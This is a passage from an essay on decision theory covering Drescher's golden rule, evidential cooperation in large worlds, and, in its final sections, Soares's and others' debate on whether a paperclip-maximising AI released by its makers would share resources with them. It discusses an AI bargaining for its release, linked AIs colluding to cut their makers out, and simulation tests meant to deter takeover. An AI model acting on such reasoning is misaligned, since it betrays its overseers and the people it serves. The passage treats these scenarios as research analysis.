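Suppose z is zero, which may seem natural if zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. One plan creates a million people with a wellbeing of 0.001 each, and another creates one person at 10. A chooser who might be any of the million expects 0.001 from the first plan and 0.00001 from the second, so she picks the first. This is a case of what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a small one with excellent lives. Setting z to 0.01 avoids it in this case, but then she would prefer not existing to some lives that are, by her own measure, worth living. Some philosophers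 deny that not existing has any value for a person, even zero. On their view, z is undefined and the chooser can't compare the plans.

Rawls avoided this difficulty by stipulating that his choosers are not an assembly of everyone who might ever live. Armstrong's objection leads to the same restriction, because anyone who is actually deciding how many people to create already exists, so her own non-existence is not a possible outcome. If she gives weight to the people she might create, her reason must come from her values.

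### Drescher's route to the golden rule

In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher, who devised the transparent-boxes problem, tries to derive an ethical rule for agents who know exactly who they are. Under this rule, they should act toward others as they would want people in similar positions to act. He gave a short version of the argument in a lecture, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009).

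Drescher first argues that an agent can reasonably act for the sake of something its act does not cause. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and say that a past state of it has property P if that state and the laws of physics together imply that Drescher will raise his right hand a billion years later. If he wants the universe of a billion years ago to have had P, he need only raise his right hand. Doing so doesn't change or cause the past, but he still has a choice about whether the past state had P, because it would have lacked P if he had kept his hand down.

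Drescher then applies this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Like Hofstadter, he expects two competent players to reach the same answer, so each cooperates for the sake of the other's cooperation.

Drescher then extends the argument to cases where the person you help is not the person who helps you. Suppose that Ann can help Bob, Bob can help Cara, and Cara can help Ann, and that each helper loses 1 unit while the recipient gains 3. If their decisions are linked, everyone gains 2 when they all help. Drescher thinks Ann should help Bob even if she knows that Cara has already helped her, just as he would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing that the other box is full. He points out that this begins to resemble the golden rule and Kant's categorical imperative, but that Ann's reason for helping still lies in her own goals.

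According to the book, as quoted in *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, people who respond to such a link without recognising it as one tend to perceive an "inherent deservedness by others of being treated well". SilasBarta illustrates the idea with ice cream. Choosing a flavour is not usually a moral question, and a person can choose well by considering only what the choice will cause. But if eating her favourite would shorten a stranger's life, she also has to consider what her choice implies about people who could do the same to her.

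### What the derivation needs

Ann must reject CDT, because helping Bob has no causal effect on what Cara does. She must also choose by policy, because a TDT agent that updates on having received Cara's help may see nothing left to gain. Drescher acknowledges in the lecture that he has no full theory of what "would be" true if an agent acted differently. He describes the proposal in *Good and Real* as a modified form of evidential theory and hopes that work by Yudkowsky and others will produce something more rigorous. Until there is such a theory, a sceptic can ask why Drescher's relation is more than a correlation, and correlations alone don't persuade a causal theorist to cooperate. Tom Clark wrote in a sympathetic 2006 review that the book had not yet made the relation intuitive or logically transparent to him.

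The step from Newcomb's problem to the prisoner's dilemma is also open to dispute. Lewis treated them as the same problem, but Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, denies that they are. One difference that matters for Drescher is that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has no stake in the result, while each prisoner would benefit from finding a line of reasoning that the other has missed. A defender can answer that the search for such a line is itself part of the linked procedure, so if one prisoner finds it, the other does too, and both defect. That answer works for copies, but when one person is cleverer than the other, the cleverer one may reasonably think that the link has broken.

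Drescher concedes that his argument assumes perfectly rational players who know that the others are perfectly rational too. He leaves open whether the link between people of limited rationality is strong enough. Oesterheld thinks the links between people on Earth are quite weak. Ann needs Cara's choice to match hers more than two thirds of the time, and Hofstadter's friends fell well short of the agreement their own game required.

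A harder problem remains even when people's decisions are perfectly linked. Everyone in Ann's circle gives once and receives once, but many moral questions arise between people who are permanently unequal. Suppose Ann is strong and will never need help, and Bob is weak and will never be able to give it. Under the policy "the strong help the weak", Ann loses 1 unit and gains nothing, so if she is self-interested and knows her position, she rejects it, as do all the other strong people, who reason as she does. She would accept it if she had an even chance of being strong or weak, since she would then expect to gain ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 unit. To extend the golden rule to Bob, Drescher would have to put Ann back behind a veil of ignorance and explain why she should choose from there. The problem is worse for animals, because a cow makes no decisions linked to Ann's. Unless Ann might have been a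 cow, or cares about cows, the derivation gives her no reason to spare one.

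## Distant civilisations with different values: acting on a compromise

Ann may never find a neighbour whose choices match hers closely enough for Drescher's argument to work, but Oesterheld considers agents much further away. If the universe is infinite, as some widely held cosmological theories imply, it contains a vast number of civilisations that can never signal to one another. Some of them will reason about decisions much as people on Earth do but want quite different things. Oesterheld argued in 2017 that each of these civilisations can serve its own values better by giving weight to the values of the others. He called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, using "multiverse" for any universe large enough to hold many such civilisations. Its later name is evidential cooperation in large worlds, and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) formalises it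 as a bargaining model.

### Two civilisations that never meet

Suppose one civilisation, the Healers, wants as little suffering as possible, and another, the Makers, wants as much great art as possible, and both care about what happens everywhere, not only in their own world. The Healers have already ended most of the suffering within their reach, so another year's work on it would gain them only 1 unit of utility. Spending that year on art would gain the Makers 3 units, because the Healers' world has hardly any. The Makers' world is full of art and untreated pain, so a year of their work would gain them 1 unit if spent on art, or gain the Healers 3 if spent on relieving pain.

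If both civilisations work for themselves, each gets 1, and if both work for each other, each gets 3. If only one helps the other, the helper gets nothing and the other gets 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but unlike twins, the players live in different circumstances and disagree about what is worth having.

Let c be the probability that the Makers help if the Healers do, and d the probability that the Makers help if the Healers don't. The Healers expect 3c from helping and 1 + 3d from working for themselves, so they should help if c − d is above 1/3. In Oesterheld's version of the case, the returns are 100 and 1 instead of 3 and 1, so they should help if c − d is above 1/100.

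The gap between c and d depends on why the Healers help. As Oesterheld points out, acting for some reason is evidence only about agents who would respond to the same reason. If the Healers take up art because this argument persuaded them, they learn something about Makers who would weigh the same argument, but nothing about a civilisation that would dismiss it. The Healers also cannot adopt the rule "everyone should help, except the Healers", because Makers who reason the same way would exempt themselves.

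The trade also requires agents to care about what happens in distant places. An egoist who cares only about her own life gets nothing from the Makers, even if they reciprocate, so she has no reason to join. An agent that wants paperclips everywhere can join, and so can one that wants everybody to be happy.

### Which decision theories accept the argument

A CDT agent refuses, because nothing the Healers do can affect the Makers. It might commit to cooperating with copies made of it later, since the commitment would cause the copies to cooperate. But the Makers are not such copies, so a commitment now has no effect on them either.

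EDT, TDT and FDT agents all accept if c exceeds d by enough, though TDT and FDT agents again count only the part of the difference that comes from shared reasoning.

UDT goes further, because it allows an agent to keep to a compromise that has turned out badly for it. In Oesterheld's example, one agent values strawberry cake at 2 and vanilla at 1, and another has the opposite tastes. They will soon share control of a machine that makes only one flavour, and they don't yet know which. Each will be able to press only one of two buttons, one that sends itself a cake and one that sends the other agent 1.2 cakes. Their decisions are perfectly linked.

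Suppose the machine turns out to make vanilla. If the agents had decided beforehand to maximise the unweighted sum of their utilities, the one who prefers vanilla now gets all the cake. They could instead reset the weights once they know the flavour, doubling the weight of the agent who likes strawberry. Each would then send cake to the other.

| Rule | Strawberry lover gets | Vanilla lover gets | Each agent's average before they know the flavour |
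|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Weights reset once they know | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Weights fixed beforehand | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

A UDT agent that prefers strawberry gives its cake away and gets none, for the same reason that it pays in counterfactual mugging. An agent that updates would instead demand new weights in the compromise or leave it.

### Faint links and many agents

Oesterheld argues that a vast number of weak correlations can matter as much as a few strong ones, even if strangers in another galaxy resemble us so little that our choices give us almost no evidence about theirs. If one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to cooperate, it can expect 10 million more cooperators.

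The reply works, but only partly because of the number of agents. Suppose there are a billion civilisations like the Healers and a billion like the Makers, and that one Healer civilisation's decision to help raises every other civilisation's probability of helping by one percentage point. About 10 million more Maker civilisations then work on suffering, which is worth 30 million units to the Healers. But about 10 million more Healer civilisations switch from suffering to art, so the Healers lose 10 million units. They lose 1 more from the first civilisation's own year of work. Halving the strength of all the links would halve both large figures and leave the decision unchanged.

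The faintness of the correlation does matter if it differs between the two groups. Suppose the decision raises the other Healers' probability of compromising by one point, but the Makers' by only 0.3 points. The gain falls to 9 million units while the loss stays at 10 million, so the Healers should keep working on suffering. The Healers therefore need to know how strongly their decisions correlate with those of people who disagree with them, relative to those of people who agree.

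Oesterheld doubts some people's suspicion that they correlate only with near-copies, who would share their values anyway. He argues that agents with all sorts of values can use the same decision theory. His example is Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, who both think non-causal considerations matter but have significantly different values. The example shows that people can share a general approach to decisions without sharing values, but not that their deliberations would match when each has to decide whether to give something up.

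Treutlein calculates how quickly the gains shrink as agents expect more of the others to share their values. The same calculation covers doubts about whether strangers reason alike, because a stranger whose decision isn't linked to one's own might as well be absent. The table applies his formulas to two kinds of agent with equal resources. Returns to spending diminish, with value growing as either the square root of the amount spent or its logarithm, which flattens faster. The logarithmic case assumes a billion units to spend. Gains are percentages of what an agent's values would receive without any compromise.

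| Share of linked agents who have one's own values | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 93% |
| 3/4 | 5% | 30% |
| 9/10 | 0.6% | 9% |

If returns diminish like a square root, the case for cooperation almost disappears once nine in ten linked agents want the same thing. The case is much stronger if returns diminish as steeply as a logarithm, because a civilisation with enormous resources then gives up very little by spending some of them on others' goals.

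These calculations assume that value adds up across the universe, which is true for a total utilitarian or a paperclip maximiser but not for an average utilitarian.

### One sum for everybody

The Healers and Makers had only two options each. Real civilisations would have to decide how much weight to give one another in every choice they make. Suppose the Healers and Makers each give the other's goal some weight but count their own double. If each has to choose between 10 units for itself and 11 for the other, it compares 20 with 11 and keeps the 10. Both would have had 11 if they had counted all units equally.

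Oesterheld concludes that cooperators should all maximise the same compromise utility function,

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

where each u is one cooperator's utility function and each λ is its weight. A theorem of Harsanyi's explains the form. If u* never ranks one prospect below another that everyone likes no better, it must be a weighted sum of this kind. Treutlein adds that the weights must be the same for everybody. When agents can vary their spending smoothly and their weights differ, some exchange would always make all of them better off.

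Neither result determines the weights. As behind the veil of ignorance, "equal weight" is undefined without a common scale for utility. One option is to rescale every utility function so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. Oesterheld objects that a millionaire might then have to spend half her fortune on a beggar's wishes and get little back, so she has no reason to accept the compromise.

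He was more hopeful about giving every utility function the same variance, which in some voting models gives everyone equal influence. Treutlein found a counterexample in which one player can give up 1 unit so that another gains 3, and the other player has nothing to offer in return. Their utilities already have the same variance, so maximising the sum requires the gift. An altruist might make it, but an agent looking for a trade would not, because it would end up worse off than with no compromise.

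Treutlein therefore prefers to choose the outcome directly and work out the weights afterwards. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without a deal. In his example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total number of units the two spend on her goal. Bob's goal has diminishing returns, with y units spent on it in either place producing √(2y) utility for him. Without a deal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, and both do better.

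### Different ideas of a fair split

Alice and Bob can't discuss which compromise to adopt, and there are alternatives to the Nash solution. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, is better for Bob.

| How they choose | Alice spends on Bob's goal | Bob spends on his own goal | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.16 |
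| Both use the Nash solution | 1.85 | 1.85 | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Both use Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.02 | 2.02 | 10.96 | 4.02 |
| Alice uses Nash, Bob uses Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1.85 | 2.02 | 11.13 | 3.93 |
| Each uses the split that gives it the whole gain | 1.25 | 2.5 | 11.25 | 3.82 |

In this example, disagreement about the split does surprisingly little harm. Even when each civilisation claims the entire gain for itself, both are better off than with no deal, because each still sends the other something. Treutlein leaves open how much agents would lose in general by choosing different solutions.

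The more serious difficulty is that Alice's restraint may not be evidence of Bob's once they follow different rules. Treutlein's formal theory can't settle this. It uses dependency equilibria, which are sets of beliefs about how the agents' actions are correlated, such that each agent's action is the best one given what it implies about the others' actions. He proves that every outcome at least as good for everyone as no deal can be such an equilibrium, which includes both of the named solutions and no deal itself.

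The agents must therefore find some other reason to expect one outcome over the rest. Treutlein hopes that many civilisations will independently think of the same simple rule based on plausible axioms. He acknowledges that this is a guess about psychology, and human economists have found more than one such rule.

### Links between unlike agents

Armstrong's self-confirming links, like the one between the deciders in Psy-Kosh's problem, can also hold between agents whose values differ a little, though only for some choices.

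The incubator's coupon, which pays $1 if the coin landed tails, can be used to show where a link of this kind breaks. Suppose everyone the machine creates wants to maximise the total value that buyers receive. Some count a winning coupon at its face value. Others like winning coupons and count each one, whoever holds it, as worth 5 cents more. The first kind, like the total utilitarian, will pay up to about 67 cents. If everybody buys at price x, the second kind values the result at

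½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1.05 − x) = 1.05 − 1.5x

and will pay up to 70 cents. At 60 cents, people who believe that they will all choose alike do all buy, so the belief is true. At 75 cents they all decline, and it is true again. At 68 cents, one kind buys and the other declines. Anyone who believed in the link at that price would be wrong, even though both kinds reason in the same way.

The link between the Healers' and the Makers' decisions has limits too. Each group gets 3 units if both help and 1 if neither does, so both will help if they believe they will choose alike. If the Makers' efforts gained the Healers only 0.8 units, the Healers would prefer mutual neglect, and the Makers could no longer expect them to choose the same way. Agents can therefore be linked in some decisions and not in others, and they have to know quite a lot about each other to tell which.

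Civilisations can also break a link by learning more about themselves. Oesterheld imagines a long line of people, each of whom can keep $2 or give $5 to the person behind them. If they don't know their places, each is very likely to have someone in front, so linked players all give. If they do know, the person at the front has nobody to receive from and keeps the $2. The second person foresees this and also keeps the $2, and so on down the line. A civilisation that learns nobody else can serve its values is like the person at the front. UDT agents can avoid this collapse by keeping to the policy they would have chosen before they knew their places.

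Estimating c and d is also circular, because the Healers have to work out what the Makers would conclude while the Makers are trying to work out the same thing about the Healers. Treutlein says that an agent can't finish forming these conditional beliefs before it starts choosing, because its choice of how to respond is part of what the other side is trying to predict. Copies can skip this step because they reach the same conclusion. The Healers and Makers have to go through it with different information and different things to lose, which makes their link weaker than the one between two Healer civilisations. As the earlier figures showed, a weaker link can make cooperation not worth it.

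### Alike in what?

If the link holds, the two civilisations reason in similar ways. Each asks which policy would best serve its own values if agents like it adopted that policy, and concludes that it should maximise u*.

The Healers and the Makers behave alike only under a general description, such as "helps others when helping takes few resources". Their specific actions may be very different. The Healers build theatres and the Makers build hospitals, because each does the work with the highest returns. A visitor who judged them by their activities might mistake the Healers for the civilisation that values art.

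Agents who act on the compromise keep their own final values. Oesterheld compares them to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic because it is dangerous not to. She acts on Catholic goals for as long as that serves her own. Similarly, he writes, agents switch to the compromise function "only because it benefits their current utility function".

Breaking the link shows the difference, as with the painted rocks in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the Healers discover that no civilisation that cares about art has ever reasoned as they do. They would stop building theatres, because they built them only to get hospitals built elsewhere. A civilisation that had come to love art would keep building them.

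The compromise also covers fewer people than concern for others would. Oesterheld gives the example of Alice, a causal decision theorist who would defect even against her own copy. She can suffer like anyone else, but a self-interested cooperator has no reason of its own to help her, because their decisions are not linked. The Makers relieve her pain only if cooperators such as the Healers care about it.

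The Healers could make the change permanent by rewriting themselves so that u* became what they really wanted. They would gain nothing, because the Makers are too far away to notice and the policy "maximise u* with the agents I am linked to" already produces the same trades. If the link later turned out to be an illusion, the rewritten Healers would keep making art even though it benefited no one they had originally cared about.

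### One goal for the whole universe?

Since the cooperators all maximise the same sum, an outside observer might well describe them as a single agent whose values are a mixture of everyone's. This might suggest that all sufficiently thoughtful agents, wherever they are, would end up pursuing one merged goal, but that is a stronger claim.

Treutlein's work on coalitions gives a reason to doubt that there would be just one such agent. In one of his examples, three players get 5, 5 and 15 if each pursues its own goal. A compromise among all three could raise this to 6, 6 and 17. But the first two players share an aim, and if they cooperate only with each other they get 8 each, leaving the third with 5, so they have no reason to accept the three-way compromise. The third player can't win them back with a better offer, because the only way for both of them to get 8 is to pursue their shared aim.

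Treutlein proves that a stable division always exists when values add up across the universe, provided that a player left out of a coalition can't count on the others to keep acting as they would have without a deal. The third player might then have to accept less than the 15 it started with. This bargain is stable, but it seems to reflect the players' relative power more than what everyone should want.

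Civilisations might converge on shared norms without agreeing on how to weigh all their goals. For example, they might ask for consent before entering another civilisation's territory, or avoid planting false beliefs in other people's minds. This is easier to believe than convergence on a set of weights, because the rules are short enough for many civilisations to think of independently, and following them takes little knowledge of what distant strangers want.

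Such norms still face the problem that Drescher's golden rule faced when one party is stronger than the other. A self-interested civilisation that knows it is stronger than any it will ever meet loses by asking for consent, unless it follows a policy chosen before it knew its strength, or its decisions are linked to those of others whose restraint it needs.

Shared reasoning doesn't favour gentle norms either. Oesterheld imagines twenty sadists playing a donation game in which the prizes are hours spent torturing a slave. If their decisions are linked closely enough, each should cooperate, because they all then get more hours. Their generosity towards one another makes the slaves suffer more than if all twenty had defected.

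## The paperclip maximiser and its makers: why cooperation need not bring kindness

The slaves in Oesterheld's example gain nothing from the sadists' cooperation, because nothing the slaves decide affects what the sadists get. Soares argued in 2022 that people who build a powerful agent could end up in a similar position. Agents that follow a logical decision theory are known for cooperating, so some people had hoped that such an agent would leave humanity a few stars even if it wanted only paperclips. Soares thinks they misunderstood why these agents cooperate.

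He illustrates the point with a variant of Newcomb's problem. Someone puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in another, whatever she expects the agent to do, and lets it take either or both. An FDT agent takes both, because the contents do not depend on what it will do. A paperclip maximiser cooperates with its copy only because this produces more paperclips, and it defects against a rock marked "cooperate".

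### Half of everything in return for release

Suppose that some people hold a paperclip maximiser on a computer and must decide whether to release it. Assume that they really can hold it, although Soares doubts this. If they release it, it will eventually control everything within reach, and it can then keep it all or give its makers half. If they don't, it gets nothing. Let a be the probability that they release it if its policy is to share, and b the probability that they release it if its policy is to keep everything. Counting everything within reach as 1, the agent expects

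share: a × ½

keep: b × 1

so it shares only if a is more than twice b.

The driver and the traveller in the desert have the same problem on a smaller scale. When the time comes to share, the agent is already free, just as the traveller is already in the city, so a CDT agent keeps everything whatever a and b are. But the traveller gives up only $1,000 for her life, so she would pay even a driver barely better than chance at reading faces. The makers ask for much more, so they have to be better judges. Suppose they judge the agent's policy correctly with probability p, whichever policy it has, and release it only if they think it will share. Then a is p and b is 1 − p. If they ask for a fraction f of everything, the agent shares when p is above 1/(2 − f).

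| Fraction the makers ask for | Accuracy they need |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% |
| 50% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 90.9% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% |

Soares imagines makers who look through the agent's code without fully understanding it and guess that there is a 50% chance it will share. That would give them a quarter of everything on average, which may seem better than waiting for someone else to release a worse agent, so they release it. But on this reasoning they would have released it whether or not it was going to share, so a and b are both 1, and the agent gets twice as much by keeping everything as by sharing. Every other paperclip maximiser in its place would also keep everything, so the makers' estimate of 50% was far too high.

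Being right about most agents doesn't solve the problem. Suppose nine in ten agents from a certain workshop care about people and will share, and the makers release every agent from there. They are right nine times in ten, but they also release any paperclip maximiser from that workshop, whatever its policy is. Soares therefore asks whether the decision to release a particular agent depends on what that agent would do.

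A smaller request needs less accuracy, so the makers might hope for a single star system, which Soares puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of everything within reach. The agent would share if a policy of sharing raised its chance of release by even that small a proportion. But the agent's policy can also depend on what it learns later. It could study how its makers reached their decision and give them the star system only if they had really checked. Soares thinks a very capable agent could become sure enough that they hadn't, since this would take only about as much evidence as 75 coin tosses provide.

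Soares also thinks that makers who could read an agent this well would hardly need the bargain. Verifying that an agent will share in return for its release is harder than verifying that it will share unconditionally, so they could look for an agent of the second kind. They might be able to recognise a generous agent but not build one. In that case, Soares suggests, they could keep the paperclip maximiser in storage until it designed a generous successor, and offer it only 0.1% of everything in return. If it refused, they could try another agent.

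One commenter replied that the agents might all refuse. If their decisions are linked, they can all hold out for half, and the makers then have to choose between getting half and getting nothing. Before it knows which of them the makers will run, each agent expects 500 times as much from holding out as from accepting 0.1%.

Linked agents could also make a deal that leaves the makers out. Suppose a rival group will release a staple maximiser, without conditions, unless the paperclip maximiser gets out first. The paperclip maximiser can accept its makers' terms and keep half of the resources. If it refuses, the staple maximiser will control everything, and can reward the refusal by devoting three quarters of the resources to paperclips. Under this deal, the paperclip maximiser gets ¾ instead of ½, the staple maximiser gets ¼ instead of nothing, and the makers get nothing. The makers are in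 the position of the third player in Treutlein's example, whom the other two have no reason to include.

### Who else the agent might meet

Soares points out that an FDT agent will sometimes cooperate with a rock. Suppose a tenth of the players it might meet are rocks marked "cooperate", and the rest are judges who can tell how it treats rocks. The judges cooperate only with players who cooperate with both judges and rocks. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that exploits rocks gets 5 from each rock and 1 from each judge, for an average of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, while an agent that cooperates with everyone gets 3. Cooperating with the rocks is better for the agent as long as they make up less than half of the players.

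The best policy depends as much on the stakes of each game as on how many players are rocks or judges. If games against rocks are worth more than nine times as much as games against judges, exploiting the rocks is better even when only a tenth of the players are rocks. Makers who release an agent without regard to its policy are in effect a rock with an enormous amount to lose. Soares doubts that many of the civilisations the agent might deal with are judges, or that all the judges together could offer it as much as half of everything within its reach.

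If Soares is wrong about this, a paperclip maximiser might treat its makers generously as long as it expected to meet judges, though its motive would still be trade. The range of partners also affects how it responds to threats, because an agent that gives in to threats attracts more of them. Soares therefore expects it to ignore makers who threaten to punish it for keeping everything.

### A little kindness

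An agent that cared slightly about its makers might spare them without any bargain. Ryan Greenblatt, who has debated the question with Soares, thinks that an agent with alien goals is somewhat likely to spend at least some of its resources, perhaps between a trillionth and a millionth, on what existing people want. He thinks such an agent might be slightly kind, which is one reason, apart from any trade, to doubt that it would kill everyone.

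How much the agent must care about people to spare them depends on how much it would lose by doing so. If it would lose one star system, it need only value their survival more than 10⁻²⁴ times as much as turning everything into paperclips. But building around a living population might also slow it down. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that one five-billionth of the reachable universe becomes unreachable every year. If other civilisations are expanding too, Matolcsi thinks a year's delay could lose the agent up to a hundred-millionth of its resources. A loss that large would require concern about 10¹⁶ times stronger than in the first case.

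Whether an agent with a little concern for people gives them anything also depends on the form of that concern. If it values each unit of resources spent on people a millionth as much as a unit spent on paperclips, however much it has already spent on either, it will spend everything on paperclips. It will give people a small share of resources only if it values their survival in particular, or if its interest in further paperclips eventually declines.

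This is an altruistic preference, and it would work just as well in a CDT agent. Soares does not deny that it would help, but he thinks giving an agent real compassion is about as hard as giving it good values in general, so makers who fail to give it good values can't count on giving it compassion by accident.

### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi's own proposal relies on a reward from a third party. If humanity, or a civilisation like it, succeeds in building a powerful agent that shares its values, it could use some of its resources to simulate worlds in which a newly built agent has just taken control. An agent that left the simulated people alone would receive ten real planets, and one that harmed them would get at best a computer to run on. An agent that had really taken control of Earth could not tell whether it was in one of these simulations.

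Let q be the probability the paperclip maximiser gives to being in a test. Sparing people gains it ten planets in a test and loses it one in reality, so even if it doesn't care about people at all, it spares them when 10q > 1 − q, which means q > 1/11.

Running more tests raises q, but this shouldn't change the decision of a UDT agent that wants as many paperclips as possible across all worlds. Let P be the prior weight of the worlds where civilisation succeeds, and T the total number of planets given to the agent there. Sparing people gains the agent PT planets and loses it 1 − P, so a million tests that give ten planets each have the same effect as one test that gives ten million. Matolcsi accepts this, but would still run many tests because the first agent to take control might not reason like a UDT agent.

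Soares objected that P might be tiny. People who give themselves a 20% chance of success may not know whether success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. If it would have taken 75 lucky coin tosses to save them, P is 2⁻⁷⁵, and the survivors could hardly buy the others one star with everything they owned. Greenblatt answered that chance also decides who is born. If Soares's own work makes disaster even one ten-billionth less likely, a little luck 35 years ago changed the odds by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses would very likely have been enough if they had come 50 years earlier. But survivors whose history diverged that long ago would have many other lost populations to rescue.

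The proposal also requires someone to want to make the trade. A total utilitarian would refuse, because ten planets can hold more good lives than one. Matolcsi says he supports the plan because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed, and he wanted to commit himself to it while he was still afraid. Dai compared this to a child vowing to spend a future fortune on comic books, a vow the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep the vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Dai replied that even such a small fraction would matter to future utilitarians, who value every extra unit of resources as much as the last.

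Soares saw no particular reason why whoever ran the tests should reward kindness to people instead of, say, building giant gold obelisks. A commenter asked why people did not already treat crows better, in case a civilisation descended from crows would reward them for it. Matolcsi answered that humanity's descendants would have an unusually strong reason to run these tests, since some of them would remember being afraid of losing. That makes them more likely to offer a reward than the descendants of crows, but it gives the agent a reason to spare people only if it can predict what those descendants will do. Greenblatt noted that it might not be able to when it first takes control, which is when it would have to give up the most to spare people.

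### Insurance between civilisations

Self-interest could also lead a civilisation to give up resources to save others. In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, Greenblatt imagines three inhabited planets, each with an independent 50% chance of losing control to an agent it builds. Each would give up a thousandth of its future resources to avoid being killed. Suppose every planet that keeps control gives resources to the agents on failed planets in exchange for sparing the inhabitants, if those inhabitants would have done the same. The chance that a given planet's people are killed then falls from ½ to ⅛, because they die only if all three planets fail.

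The agents on each planet don't have to care about the other planets. But agents who already know their planet has succeeded gain nothing by paying, so they must keep to the policy that was best before they knew. The agents on the failed planets can be pure paperclip maximisers, and they can receive their payment through ordinary trade because all three planets are in the same universe.

Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a visible tumour who wants to join an insurance pool against cancer. The other members would do better without him, so he has to hope for charity. Greenblatt replied that the smoker could have joined at the age of ten, before he started smoking. A civilisation that doesn't yet know how competent it is can likewise adopt a policy of mutual insurance now. Even if each civilisation has an 85% chance of failing, twenty independent ones would all fail only about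 4% of the time, and each survivor would have to cover between five and six others on average.

But independence is a strong assumption. If the three planets all succeed or fail together with probability c, each is lost with probability c/2 + (1 − c)/8. When c is 0.8 this is 42.5%, so the insurance hardly helps. Soares thinks failures would be highly correlated, because whether a civilisation fails may depend mostly on how hard the problem is.

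He is also suspicious of a contract that becomes void if one of the parties thinks about it too carefully. He would keep to a policy chosen in ignorance of some distant digit of π, but a civilisation's competence is closely tied to its ability to reason, and he doubts that a competent civilisation should ignore its own competence. This is a version of the disagreement over Armstrong's never-existence insurance, and again depends on which prior the agent giving something up should use. Greenblatt's case is stronger than the one Armstrong rejected, because the civilisations already exist and are still uncertain about their fate.

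### Contract or charity

Soares had also argued that survivors could not know which agents had arisen in the worlds that failed, and would therefore waste resources on agents that never existed. He dropped this objection while negotiating a bet that Matolcsi had proposed. The survivors don't have to guess, because they can wait until they find a species in their own part of the universe that is about to release such an agent.

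Soares then suggested a simpler arrangement. The survivors could introduce themselves, buy the makers from the agent for one star and give the makers another, instead of hiding and later paying two stars to an agent that had left one to its makers. The agent would only need to have kept a record of its makers' minds in case somebody wanted them. Even a CDT paperclip maximiser would accept such a sale if it expected to meet buyers. Matolcsi still wanted to run some tests, because an agent might discover that no buyers were within its reach.

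A buyer acting on an insurance contract, rather than out of kindness, would first check that those it rescued would have rescued it. Soares observes that people who say they would save a doomed alien species don't usually add this condition, which suggests they would be acting out of concern for the aliens. He accepts that a non-negligible share of buyers would be honouring a contract. But others might want human minds for purposes of their own, so he expects the results of such sales to be strange more often than pleasant.

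### An agent built to serve "my makers"

Cooperation among agents can harm people even when their own agent is designed to benefit them. Suppose people on Earth build a UDT agent to benefit whoever made it. Elsewhere, outsiders run a million simulated worlds, each with its own people and its own agent, and every agent sees exactly what the one on Earth sees. If the simulated agents start a certain project, the outsiders will give each simulated population a future worth 1, and otherwise they will give them nothing. On Earth, the same project would kill everyone, while refusing it would lead to a future worth 10.

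All the agents run the same program, so they make the same choice. If the program gives equal weight to every population that might have made it, starting the project is worth 1,000,000 and refusing is worth 10. In that case, the agent on Earth starts the project, and its makers die to benefit people they have never heard of.

The makers could have avoided this by putting a fixed description of themselves in the utility function instead of "whoever made me". Starting the project would then be worth 0 and refusing would be worth 10, even to an agent that could not tell which world it was in. The agent would therefore refuse, and the million simulated populations would get nothing.
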